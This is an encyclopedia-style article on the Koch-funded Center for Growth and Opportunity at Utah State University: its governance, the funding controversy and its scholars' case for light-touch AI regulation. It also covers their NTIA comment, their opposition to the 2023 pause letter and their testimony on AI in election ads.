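# The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University and light-touch AI policy

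## The centre, its funding and its technology staff

The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University (CGO) is a nonprofit research centre in Logan, Utah. It opened in 2017 with money from the Charles Koch Foundation. Koch is an industrialist and a prominent backer of conservative causes. The centre's staff study public policy on technology and innovation, immigration, and the environment. In 2023 several of its technology scholars argued to Congress, federal agencies and the public that markets and existing law could deal with most harms from artificial intelligence. They made this case in, for example, a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Their position is usually called light-touch regulation, which means relying on existing law, voluntary standards and narrow fixes rather than new AI-specific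 duties or regulators.

In 2018, three of the centre's nine research areas concerned public lands, and technology was not yet its most visible subject. When the Charles Koch Foundation, a donor to the centre, profiled it in *The Center for Growth and Opportunity* (2021), the technology staff were working on broadband, benefits that gig workers could carry from job to job, and how misinformation on social media affects voting. They also ran a regular poll on attitudes to companies such as Google and Facebook. The immigration programme studied immigrants' role in economic and cultural life. On the environment, the centre had published a book on the economist Elinor Ostrom and a paper on how nonprofits and landowners could protect endangered species together. Students do much of the work, and some are lead authors.

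### The 2017 gift

In May 2017 Utah State University announced a joint gift of $50 million to its Jon M. Huntsman School of Business (*USU Huntsman School of Business Receives $50 Million Gift*). The Huntsman Foundation gave $25 million to quadruple the Huntsman Scholar Program, a selective undergraduate business programme, to 400 students. The Charles Koch Foundation gave the other $25 million, which launched the centre, as the student newspaper, The Utah Statesman, reported in *Koch Foundation to fund new research institution at USU*.

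The Koch half also paid for people in the business school. An attachment to the gift agreement, Utah State University's *Proposal to Support the Jon M. Huntsman School of Business*, lists six faculty posts, at least three of them tenure-track, full tuition for 20 graduate fellows a year, $6,000 stipends for 20 undergraduate research fellows, and $1,000 stipends for 30 students in the Koch Scholars Program, a weekly discussion group. Both halves of the gift supported students, but the Koch money went to students with a tie to the centre. The six professors and the graduate fellows were to give a significant part of their time to the centre.

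Accounts of the yearly payments differ. A 2018 ThinkProgress investigation, *New center stokes fears that Utah university is becoming ‘Koch U’*, put them at $2.5 million to the centre for ten years. The Utah Statesman's *Task force created to monitor the controversial Koch donation* (2018) cited the foundation's contract with the university and put the maximum at $1.25 million a year until 2027. Both could be right if the foundation sent half of each year's money to the university and half directly to the centre, but neither outlet explains the difference.

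The Utah State University Board of Trustees approved the affiliation at a special meeting on 6 May 2017, from 7:36 to 7:43 a.m. (*Minutes of the Special Meeting*, 2017). Its resolution described the costs as "primarily funded" by the Koch gift.

### Purpose and control

Utah State University's *Affiliation Agreement* (2017) ties the centre to the university. It gives the centre's mission as improving well-being by studying how people, companies and the state deal with one another. The centre is a separate nonprofit corporation with its own board, employees and liabilities, and neither party may act as the other's agent. The agreement lasts fifteen years, with yearly renewals after that.

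The university controls the centre mostly through appointments. Its president and the dean of the business school approved the first board and can reject later nominees, but the board nominates new members and alone chooses the centre's director. The president and dean also appoint an academic director from the university's faculty, though the centre's director can reject their candidate. The academic director guides the research and education programmes and must approve any professor who takes a position or receives research support there. The first academic director was Frank Caliendo, who already headed the university's economics and finance department.

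In Utah Public Radio's *Utah State University Responds To Student Protest of Koch Donation* (2017), the university's spokesman, Tim Vitale, said Caliendo would oversee all the centre's research through "a yay-or-nay process". The agreement itself does not make the academic director's approval a condition of publishing, though it does require him to keep the university informed of forthcoming publications. It also binds the centre to university policy on academic freedom and professional responsibility. Under the trademark licence attached to the agreement, the university can protect its reputation by requiring the centre to stop using the university's name on a particular publication.

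The centre advises governments, but one clause bars it from attempting to influence legislation, as the tax code defines that phrase. Another requires it to notify the university before it testifies to a legislature or other government body, though it does not need permission.

The phrase "at Utah State University" in the centre's name does not signal endorsement, and the licence allows the university to demand an explicit disclaimer. The centre's staff announcements, including *Neil Chilson, Former Chief Technologist at the Federal Trade Commission*, carry a disclaimer that the views its scholars express in the press are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of the centre or the university. An argument about AI from a CGO scholar is therefore attributable to that scholar, with CGO as the employer at the time.

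### The criticism of 2018 and the replies

Students protested within weeks of the gift, projecting the word "Sold" onto the business school at night. In February 2018 the Faculty Senate voted 26 to 21 to set up a task force to monitor the money. The most detailed criticism came that October from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, and UnKoch My Campus, a network of students, faculty and activists that campaigns against donor influence. Their press release, *$25 Million Koch-funded Think Tank at Utah State University Targets Public Lands* (2018), called on the university to rescind the gift agreement and cut its ties with the Center for Growth and Opportunity.

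Their first charge was that the centre had taken over the work of Strata Policy, a Koch-funded think tank in Logan known for reports opposing renewable-energy subsidies and supporting the privatisation of public land. Staffing records largely support this. A student-written article in The Utah Statesman in 2019 found that the new centre had hired 13 of Strata's 19 staff and that the two organisations shared a legal address. ThinkProgress found that Strata's former chief executive, Blake Dursteler, was running the centre and that Strata's former board chair, Derek Johnson, was on the centre's board. Johnson was also a vice president of the Charles Koch Institute. Vitale replied that the centre "has no relationship with Strata", which may be true of legal ties but doesn't explain the overlap in people. Strata's founder, the political scientist Randy Simmons, told ThinkProgress in 2018 that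 his only role at the centre was as an affiliated faculty member. Later tax filings list him as an employee, paid $153,609 in 2022 and $142,083 in 2023.

The critics also said the university had too little oversight of the centre. According to Public News Service, they quoted a university lawyer who had written that the centre is "not a USU entity and its employees are not USU employees". The lawyer's statement matches the affiliation agreement, but the agreement also gives the university a say over the board and the academic director, so the press release's claim that the centre "lacks university oversight" is too strong.

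Their claim that the centre had a veto over the hiring of the six new professors rests on an inference. All six had to be affiliates of the centre, and nobody could become an affiliate without the academic director's approval, so he could have kept a candidate out of one of those posts by refusing it. But the president and dean appoint the academic director, who is a university professor, and the gift attachment leaves selection to the university's normal procedures. The centre did have indirect influence, because its director could block a nominee for academic director.

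The charge about donor interests concerned only land and energy. Koch Industries extracts and refines oil and gas, and it logs and grazes cattle on public land, so it stood to gain from looser rules there. The press release contained no mention of a comparable stake in technology policy.

The underlying question was whether the foundation could use its yearly payments as leverage. Ralph Wilson, a co-founder of UnKoch My Campus, pointed students to a clause that lets the foundation stop paying at its sole discretion with 30 days' notice, according to The Utah Statesman's *UnKoch USU*. Vitale did not dispute that the foundation could leave at any time, but said that the university could too, if it felt undue pressure, and that many donors pay in instalments. The 2017 terms were looser than those of an earlier Koch gift. UnKoch My Campus' *Violations of Academic Freedom, Faculty Governance,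 and Academic Integrity* (2016) reproduces a 2008 agreement under which the foundation paid up to $25,000 a year towards each of five Utah State professors and could withhold the money if they were "not advancing" its stated purposes, which included individual freedom and private property. ThinkProgress, which was critical of the centre, reported that the 2017 agreement gave the foundation no veto over professors and no oversight of the curriculum.

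The foundation's director of university relations, John Hardin, told Utah Public Radio that scholars have "got to be the ones to decide" which questions to ask and which data to use. Parker Jeppesen, then the centre's communications director, told the student paper in 2019 that the centre's donors were "completely walled off from the research process."

### What funding can and cannot show

Jeppesen's reply deals with interference, and none of the critics produced a case in which the foundation changed or suppressed a CGO paper. The closest evidence came from one anonymous business-school employee, who told ThinkProgress that students at Strata and the centre were often afraid to present results contrary to the organisations' aims.

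Separating donors from researchers does not stop donors from choosing whom to fund. A foundation that favours free markets does not need to edit papers if it funds a centre whose staff already favour them. Charlie Ruger, an official of the Charles Koch Foundation, described the foundation's approach in a 2016 conference talk transcribed by UnKoch My Campus. If a university spends the money on anything other than what it proposed, he said, "best of luck but the next check isn't coming". Such funding is good evidence about which questions a centre will take up, whom it will hire and which conclusions it is unlikely to publish. CGO's work on AI is therefore likely to favour light-touch policy, and readers will probably find the best case against that position elsewhere.

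The source of the money is poor evidence about whether a given argument is sound. If a paper claims that fraud law already covers fraud by chatbot, anyone can check the statute, whoever paid for the paper. Funding matters more where outsiders cannot check, for example when an author chooses which cases to mention or how to word a poll. The Charles Koch Foundation's profile gives a small example from immigration policy, though one chosen by the donor. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, criticised the centre's creation in 2017 and cited its research in 2020.

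### The centre's accounts

ProPublica's *Center For Growth And Opportunity* collects the nonprofit's yearly tax returns. Contributions made up at least 99 per cent of the centre's revenue every year.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.54 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| 2019 | 5.49 | 5.22 |
| 2020 | 5.32 | 5.98 |
| 2021 | 4.83 | 5.22 |
| 2022 | 8.98 | 7.32 |
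| 2023 | 7.16 | 7.49 |
| 2024 | 0.23 | 3.14 |

The 2017 pledge alone cannot account for the centre's revenue in its peak years. Even at $2.5 million a year, it would have covered about a third of 2023 revenue. ProPublica's summaries do not name the other donors or show whether the Koch foundation gave more than it had pledged. In January 2025, *Program areas at Center for Growth and Opportunity*, from the commercial tax-record database Cause IQ, listed a $1.2 million grant from the foundation but did not give its year.

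Revenue then fell by 97 per cent in 2024, and the centre ended that year with $703,000 in net assets. It paid its leading technology staff less than half of what it had paid them in 2023, which fits with their leaving partway through the year. Several of them went to the Abundance Institute, a new nonprofit led by CGO's former executive director.

### The technology staff and their ideas

That executive director was Christopher Koopman, who had run the technology policy programme at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia that also takes Koch money. He came to Utah in April 2018 as senior director of strategy and research, having worked on regulation, competition and the sharing economy, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Tech policy scholar to lead strategy and research*. Eli Dourado, an economist who joined later as a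 senior research fellow, had directed the same Mercatus programme before becoming the first policy employee of Boom Technology, a supersonic aircraft startup. The Utah centre hired him to study physical technology and the barriers to building it, such as slow infrastructure projects.

Neil Chilson made AI an explicit part of the programme's remit. A lawyer and computer scientist, he had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, and an adviser to its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen. He then guided policy and grant decisions on technology at Stand Together, Charles Koch's philanthropic network. At CGO he led work on how different kinds of regulation help or hinder innovation, focusing on AI and antitrust. Will Rinehart and Taylor Barkley also worked on technology policy there. The 2023 tax filing lists both among the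 better-paid employees, Barkley at $193,183 and Rinehart at $118,175.

The connection to Mercatus matters for the centre's ideas as well as its staff's careers. Adam Thierer, a researcher at Mercatus, gave the best-known statement of permissionless innovation in a 2014 book of that name. The principle is that people may try new technologies without prior approval, and that society deals with harms as they appear. Thierer contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which a developer must first show that a product is safe. He would put the burden of proof on the regulator, who would have to make a compelling case of serious harm before stepping in. He argues that a policy built around worst cases also prevents the best outcomes, and that nobody sees the inventions a permit system stops. The usual objection is that a remedy after the fact comes too late when harms are irreversible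 or fall on people who never chose the risk.

Light-touch regulation is a more modest idea than permissionless innovation. It concerns which rules apply once a product reaches the public, whereas permissionless innovation concerns what happens before then. A person could favour existing law for most uses of AI and still want prior approval for a few dangerous ones. Thierer's admirers tend to support both ideas. CGO's announcements of Koopman, Dourado and Chilson do not use the phrase "permissionless innovation", but they show a similar outlook. Dourado's lists "eliminating barriers to entrepreneurs" among his aims, and in Chilson's he complains that too many organisations look at revolutionary technologies and "see nothing but threats".

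## Its argument that markets hold AI developers accountable

Chilson and Rinehart (2023) make an economic case for light-touch regulation of AI in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. Both were senior research fellows at CGO when they submitted the comment to the NTIA on 12 June 2023.

The NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy but cannot impose binding rules. That April it had asked the public 34 questions in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). It asked how audits, assessments and certifications could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, safe and effective. It also asked who should pay for audits, whether accountability measures could backfire, and what role government should have, "if any". The request defined AI to include automated systems that could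 meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Chilson and Rinehart replied that this definition covered nearly all significant software.

Five free-market think tanks, most of them focused on state policy, cosigned the comment: the Beacon Center of Tennessee, the Frontier Institute, the John Locke Foundation, the Mississippi Center for Public Policy and the James Madison Institute. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute also signed, and John Villasenor signed in a personal capacity.

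The authors mainly complained that the NTIA had ignored markets. They found only one substantive mention, a remark that assurance can help create "marks of quality in the marketplace". They argued that this had the relationship backwards, because markets produce accountability. The complaint is only partly fair. The NTIA had described voluntary schemes at Microsoft, Google and Rolls-Royce, and had asked which accountability mechanisms were already in use, but it did not directly ask whether customers already discipline developers.

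### The five channels

Chilson and Rinehart call markets "the primary source of accountability" for software. A software company answers to consumers, business customers and investors, and it has a reputation to protect. General laws and social norms stand behind all of these. The authors describe five ways in which the pressure works:

- **Competition.** Customers who dislike a product can go to a rival, and the threat of losing them pushes a company to improve.
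- **Reputation.** Bad experiences become known and put off people who have not bought yet.
- **Customer feedback.** Reviews and ratings tell a company what is wrong, and ignoring them costs it customers.
- **Pricing.** A company that charges more than its product is worth loses business to one that offers better value.
- **Transparency.** Customers ask how a company makes its product or handles their data, and can then hold it to the answers.

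The paper cites no evidence for this part of the argument. It is plausible that markets hold developers accountable where customers can notice a fault, trace it to the product and switch. A programmer whose AI assistant writes broken code will find out quickly and can cancel the subscription, but a bank whose lending model slightly underrates one group of applicants may never notice.

Developers have a mixed record on transparency. In the NTIA's eventual report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, Ellen Goodman (2024) compared what developers disclosed about their models. In March 2023 Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for its LLaMA model. Four months later it described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to detail how it had built the dataset for GPT-4. The BigScience project, by contrast, documented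 the training sources of its BLOOMZ model in detail. Chilson and Rinehart could answer, perhaps correctly, that companies stop publishing what customers do not value, but researchers and people affected by a model also need the information, and they may not be customers.

Chilson and Rinehart think audits, certifications, impact assessments and privacy by design can be useful when companies adopt them to win customers or investors, and can revise them as demand changes. They object to making these measures compulsory without first finding a market failure. They treat government use of AI differently because a public agency has no profit motive and gets no quick feedback from customers. They want that use to face constitutional limits, public participation and oversight by bodies such as congressional committees and inspectors general.

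### Market failure and the four conditions

A market failure is a case in which a real market falls short of the Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Economists usually distinguish four kinds:

- **Externalities** are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.
- **Asymmetric information** exists when one side, usually the seller, knows much more than the other about quality or risk.
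- **Public goods** are things that many people can use at once and that a supplier cannot withhold from those who do not pay, so private firms supply too little of them.
- **Market power** allows a firm with few serious rivals to raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers.

Chilson and Rinehart dismiss public goods and market power in a footnote. They argue that an AI tool is not a public good because a company can refuse to serve people who do not pay for it, and they saw no evidence of market power. The point about public goods is right for a subscription chatbot but less convincing for knowledge about safety. If one company pays to discover a dangerous flaw and publishes the result, its rivals benefit for free, so each company has a reason to do too little of this research.

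The paper accepts that asymmetric information and externalities could leave AI companies with too little accountability. A buyer may lack the expertise to judge a model, and a model's decisions may affect people who never used it. But the paper argues that such failures can be temporary because entrepreneurs profit by fixing them, and it cites new firms that sell AI certifications as an example.

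Even a real market failure does not justify intervention on its own. They set four conditions:

1. There is a demonstrated market failure or another clearly identified problem.
2. The government can show that its remedy would improve the outcome.
3. The benefits exceed the costs, including indirect costs such as lost economic efficiency.
4. The design keeps side effects small, especially damage to the accountability that markets already provide.

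These conditions are fairly conventional. They draw on Executive Order 12866, a 1993 order on how federal agencies should justify regulations, and on the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. The paper adds the claim that markets are already an accountability system, which a badly designed mandate could damage.

They cite privacy experiments to show that remedies often fail. Adam Chilton and Omri Ben-Shahar (2016) tested simplified privacy disclosures and found no significant change in people's understanding of them, willingness to share information, or expectations about their rights. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein (2012) found that people who felt more control over the publication of their data often disclosed more and riskier information.

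These are good reasons to doubt that another consumer notice would help. They are weaker evidence against audits, which experts carry out and regulators or corporate buyers can read. They also weaken the paper's own argument that transparency holds companies accountable. If consumers do not respond to simple disclosures required by a government, it is hard to see why they would respond to voluntary ones. The best reply to this objection is probably that a few well-informed buyers, such as large businesses, can discipline a company on behalf of everyone else.

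Chilson and Rinehart also cite Meta, which in June 2022 settled a Justice Department case about discriminatory housing advertisements and dropped a targeting tool called Special Ad Audience. They say that follow-up research "seems to confirm the changes had little effect", but their own footnote dates the study to December 2019, so it cannot have measured the effects of the 2022 settlement. Its title shows that it compared bias in Special Ad Audience with bias in an earlier tool. It found that removing demographic data from a system's inputs can fail to prevent biased outputs. This supports their view that simple fixes may not work, but it fits poorly with their claim that nobody had formally shown a discriminatory effect.

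The side effects that worry them most are those that would weaken the market's own discipline. They describe four:

- Fixed rules on how companies market AI could make communication with customers less accurate (displaced market signals).
- Compliance costs could keep small firms out and leave large ones with less to fear from rivals (reduced competition).
- Companies could turn their attention from users to paperwork (misplaced incentives).
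- Established firms could shape the rules to protect themselves (regulatory capture).

### A worked example: the Illinois audit rule

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits start in 2028. Chilson and Rinehart wrote their comment three years before the law, so applying their conditions to it is this reference's example, not their view.

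There is a reasonable case for a market failure. Outsiders cannot fully check a developer's safety testing without access to its systems, and voluntary disclosures vary widely. Much of the harm from a serious accident could also fall on people who had bought nothing from the developer. Whether this counts as "demonstrated" depends on how strictly one reads the word. Chilson and Rinehart also write of showing the "likely existence" of a failure, and the rule probably passes by that standard.

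It is harder to show that the remedy would work. Goodman recorded commenters' warnings about a shortage of qualified evaluators, incomplete standards, and auditors who come to depend on the companies that hire them. Chilson and Rinehart raise a further doubt by citing a study in which 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for government services. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. AI auditors might disagree just as much about a vague property such as fairness. They should disagree less about narrower questions, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it promised.

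Illinois will have no results before 2028. If read strictly, the paper's demand for proof that a remedy works would block almost any new kind of rule, because the evidence comes only from trying it. A fixed date for reviewing the audits would be a sensible compromise, consistent with the paper's recommendation that any mandate be reviewed frequently.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). Audit fees would be small beside that, though staff time and delayed releases could cost more. The benefit of audits is the reduction in the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. If, for illustration, audits cost $100 million a year in total and a disaster would cost $100 billion, the audits would pay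 for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can currently measure a change that small, so whether audits are worth the cost depends heavily on judgement.

The side effects look manageable. A rule for large developers does not directly burden small entrants, although a growing company would face new costs when it crossed the threshold. If audit results are public, they could give buyers better information and so strengthen market signals. Box-checking and capture are more serious risks, since large developers and audit firms have the most to gain from shaping the standards. The rule does fairly well on market failure, cost and side effects, but its effectiveness is unproven.

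### Where the argument is weakest

Four of the argument's weak points matter most for AI.

An AI system can harm people who are not its customers. Suppose an employer's AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant. The employer is the customer, and it may be happy with a system that saves time. The applicant cannot switch to another product and may not know which one the employer used.

Chilson and Rinehart concede that externalities of this kind can occur, and their best reply is existing law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination whether or not a computer helped with the decision. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act do the same for housing and lending. If a driverless car causes an accident, the manufacturer or its suppliers can face a product liability claim. The FTC can also act against deceptive practices and unfair ones. A practice is unfair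 if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

This is a strong reply where a victim can identify the harm and its cause. But Goodman points out that people may not know an AI system is involved, which can stop them from asserting rights they already have. Existing law may therefore need some AI-specific disclosure to work properly. The authors leave room for this by accepting new rules, including AI-specific statutes, where existing law leaves a clear gap.

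Market discipline is less suited to rare but very large harms because it relies on repeated feedback. A company learns from complaints and lost sales, and its rivals learn from its mistakes. A one-time disaster gives no such warning, and a company can't pay damages greater than its assets and insurance. If policymakers must wait for a demonstrated failure, they might not act until after the damage. Critics of permissionless innovation make the same objection.

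A fair defense of the comment is that anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and if imagination were enough, a government could justify almost any restriction. The phrase "likely existence" also leaves room for forecasts, laboratory tests and near misses as evidence. But the comment gives no guidance on how probable a very large harm must be before government may act. That question hardly matters for most consumer software, but it may be the main one for the most capable AI models.

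The paper says in a footnote that companies "may not fully understand how the model arrives at certain results" and that this may complicate the analysis of information asymmetry, but it doesn't develop the point. It deserves more attention. Ordinarily, the seller knows about a defect and the buyer does not, so disclosure, a warranty or a good reputation can help. If neither side knows about the defect, the seller has nothing to disclose and buyers cannot reward the safer product.

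One reply is that people often use things they do not fully understand and judge them by results. Courts can also hold a company liable for an injury even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning. Regulators and auditors, too, may understand a model no better than its developer does. These points are an argument against rules that require a full explanation of a model, but a much weaker one against compulsory testing, which can show how a poorly understood product behaves. Some commenters recommended the premarket review of medical devices to the NTIA as a precedent.

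In 2023 the authors saw "no evidence of monopolization or even concentrated market power" in AI. Later figures are mixed. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026, Fortune reported (November 2026). OpenAI's almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion, according to The Next Web (November 2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI's revenue therefore fell from more than twice Anthropic's to about 60 per cent of it. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not, as Axios (October 2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Still, an entrenched monopolist would not normally lose its lead within a year.

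The cost of entry counts against the argument that markets hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and very few companies could match that. Cheaper alternatives exist, such as Ergo, but its developer, Amazon, is also a large company. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo, whose weights anyone can download, passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

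The 2023 claim now looks too strong for the most capable models, though these figures do not show a monopoly. Competition among a few companies can keep prices down and quality up. It does less to fix a weakness that all of them share, because customers cannot switch to a better product. Defenders of the comment could reply that antitrust law is the right tool against market power, and that costly audit rules might leave even fewer competitors.

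### Rival comments and the NTIA's report

The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations or people writing on behalf of institutions. Many disagreed with where Chilson and Rinehart placed the burden of proof. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wrote in its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) that designers and deployers "must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective". In its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), the research institute Data & Society discussed the regulations it thought accountability would need. Goodman lists the institute among the supporters of a mandatory framework.

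Business groups took positions closer to CGO's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) favoured risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law. The International Center for Law & Economics shared CGO's objection to the NTIA's broad definition of AI.

Some AI developers favoured mandates. According to Goodman, Anthropic recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release, and Microsoft supported licences for the most general and capable models. This may mean that companies close to the technology saw risks that the market would not handle. It also fits Chilson and Rinehart's warning about capture, because an established company can afford a licence more easily than a new rival. The companies' comments alone do not show which explanation is right.

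In its March 2024 report, the NTIA went against CGO on the central question by urging federal agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems as needed, in some cases before release. Alan Davidson, who led the agency, compared these evaluations to the financial audits of public companies and said that government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", as quoted in Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, preferred voluntary frameworks. She said in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers rather than "more auditors and lawyers".

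The report partly overlaps with the CGO comment. Goodman names market pressure as one way to hold companies accountable, alongside regulation and legal liability, and she expects better information to help companies compete on safety. She discusses information asymmetry at length. The report also recommends work on how existing liability rules apply to AI, with additions where needed. But Chilson and Rinehart treat markets as the main way to hold companies accountable, rather than one of several.

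The overlap is weak evidence that CGO influenced the report. Other commenters also wanted to build on existing law, and market pressure and information asymmetry are standard ideas in economics. Goodman lists the R Street Institute, the Chamber of Commerce, OpenAI and three trade groups as commenters who thought voluntary commitments would be enough, but she does not list CGO.

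## Its 2023 advice on an AI pause and election ads, and its polls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree to a "public and verifiable" pause, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the text quoted in Reason. The signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, feared that labs were building systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control", as Commonweal quoted them.

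CGO's technology scholars opposed the pause. Their fullest reply, *Pausing AI development would be a mistake*, appeared in USA Today in May 2023. The Senate Rules Committee's biography of Neil Chilson lists the article among his publications. The list omits co-authors, such as Rinehart on the NTIA comment, so Chilson may not have written the article alone.

### The article against a pause

Chilson instead asked Congress to pause AI legislation for at least a year and federal agencies to hold off on new regulation, while American companies extended their lead over other countries.

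His main reason was that the government did not know enough. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, senators kept comparing AI with social media. Chilson replied that driverless cars, diagnostic tools and support chatbots have little in common with one another, let alone with social media. He also thought AI was changing so fast that a rule could be out of date within a month, and that a bad rule might block inventions nobody had foreseen.

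He was especially worried about licences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the same hearing that a national or international body should license AI developers. Chilson argued that licences and compulsory testing before release would give today's successful companies a "government-created moat" and leave out open-source developers, who publish their software for others to use and change. He preferred to let many people try many things, with some failing, and to let norms develop from what they learned. He argued that rules written early would reflect the views of the loudest people in the debate.

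Some of this argument doesn't apply to the pause proposed in the letter. Chilson pointed out that Google had used machine learning to stop 1.43 million apps that broke its policies, and that Apple had blocked more than 400 million fraudulent accounts. Those systems already existed and would have kept running during a halt to training models beyond GPT-4. The examples are more relevant to a broad licensing scheme, which could have covered such systems.

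The argument about speed can also count against waiting. If AI changes so much in a month, Congress would not necessarily understand it any better after a year. Fast change is a good reason to write rules about harms rather than particular techniques, and to review them often, but it is a weaker reason to write none. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal's opposing view: "You need to do legislation and learn at the same time."

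Will Rinehart, also at CGO, had made the case about foreign rivals a month earlier in Marketplace's *Could pausing AI development do more harm than good?* (2023). He said Chinese companies could use the six months to catch up, and he complained that the letter called for industry standards without saying what they should be. He wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to bring cases against companies that harmed consumers. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the letter, replied that he could not see what strategic objective anyone could achieve with a system that made up chess moves. His reply depended on the weakness of 2023 models. Models have since become far more capable, which makes both Rinehart's worry about China and the signatories' worry about control more serious.

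Learning by doing faces the usual objection to permissionless innovation, that some harms are irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies, and nobody could undo an epidemic that a model had helped someone to start. The article did not address such cases. They are the best argument for licensing, and they are a particular problem for open-source developers, because requiring a licence for only the most capable models would spare most small companies but still restrict the open release of those models. The signatories' position also had a problem, because it is hard to become confident that a system is safe without building and testing something like it.

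The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) raised another objection to the letter in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*. He asked what proof would allow progress to resume, and feared that politicians could extend a pause indefinitely. Chilson's proposal had the same flaw, because he asked for a wait of "at least one year" and gave no test for ending it. He listed questions for Congress to settle first, such as whether particular uses of AI created new risks and whether existing rules covered them, but he did not say who should answer them or how good the answers had to be. The four conditions in his and Rinehart's NTIA comment three weeks later were stricter.

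The labs did not pause. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* reported that President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and security that autumn. Congress passed no broad AI law in the year after the article, which was much of what Chilson had asked of it, though ordinary gridlock could explain this just as well as his advice.

### Sarah's campaign ad

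On 27 September 2023 Chilson testified at a Senate Rules Committee hearing on AI and elections. He discussed two bills, one to require labels on political ads containing AI-generated footage and one to ban deceptive AI-generated media about candidates. In *The Integral Role of AI Tools in Modern Political Discourse*, Chilson (2023) described an imaginary account manager called Sarah making an AI-generated ad, to show how hard such ads are to define.

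Sarah asks ChatGPT for ten variations on her idea. She edits the script in Microsoft Word, which predicts her next words, and translates it into Spanish and Hmong with Google Translate. A colleague finds stock photos in a database that a computer vision system has tagged. A second colleague films new footage with a camera whose software finds faces, corrects for flaws in the lens and steadies the picture.

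The editors cut the video by editing its transcript. They remove traffic noise, add a synthetic voiceover, replace power lines with blue sky, and erase bystanders. To reach Hindi speakers without filming the ad again, the team then uses HeyGen, a program that translates the speech and alters the video so that the actors appear to be speaking Hindi. Advertising algorithms determine who sees the ad and adjust its content to get more email sign-ups.

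Chilson concluded that there is no principled line between traditional tools and generative AI, and that lawyers would struggle to tell a client that an ad contained no AI-generated content. Cautious campaigns would therefore label everything. Voters would learn nothing from a label that appeared on every ad, true or not, and in a small online ad it would take up space the speaker needed.

This is a good argument against requiring a label for any use of AI. It is weaker against the bill he was discussing, S.1596, the REAL Political Advertisements Act, whose label applied to "image or video footage" made wholly or partly with generative AI. On an ordinary reading, that would exclude the script, the translations, the noise removal and the targeting, but probably include the blue sky and the Hindi lip movements. The bill still has a real problem, because removing a power line would require the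 same notice as fabricating an opponent's words.

A better definition could focus on what the viewer is led to believe. Chilson himself cited a Google policy that does this by requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events", while exempting edits that do not matter to the ad's claims. If Google can apply that test, a legislature could at least try to write a similar one. But the First Amendment does not bind Google, and a company can fix a bad policy much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

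### The two bills and technology-neutral law

Chilson also complained that S.1596 was mostly not about AI. It would have extended federal election rules to more online ads whether or not they used AI, a change the Honest Ads Act had already proposed. He traced that idea to Russian-sponsored ads in 2016 and said recent evidence suggested they had not swayed the election. But the study he cited was about a Russian influence campaign on Twitter, so it is only indirect evidence about paid ads.

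Chilson was harsher about S.2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Part of its definition of deceptive media covered AI-altered content that would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original. He objected that this could include a truthful ad. A campaign that shortened an opponent's speech with modern editing software might face a lawsuit, while one that could afford to do the same work by hand would not. He called the bill "an incumbent protection act", arguing that cheap tools help new candidates most. He also thought it improper for a federal statute to create automatic liability under defamation law, which belongs to the states.

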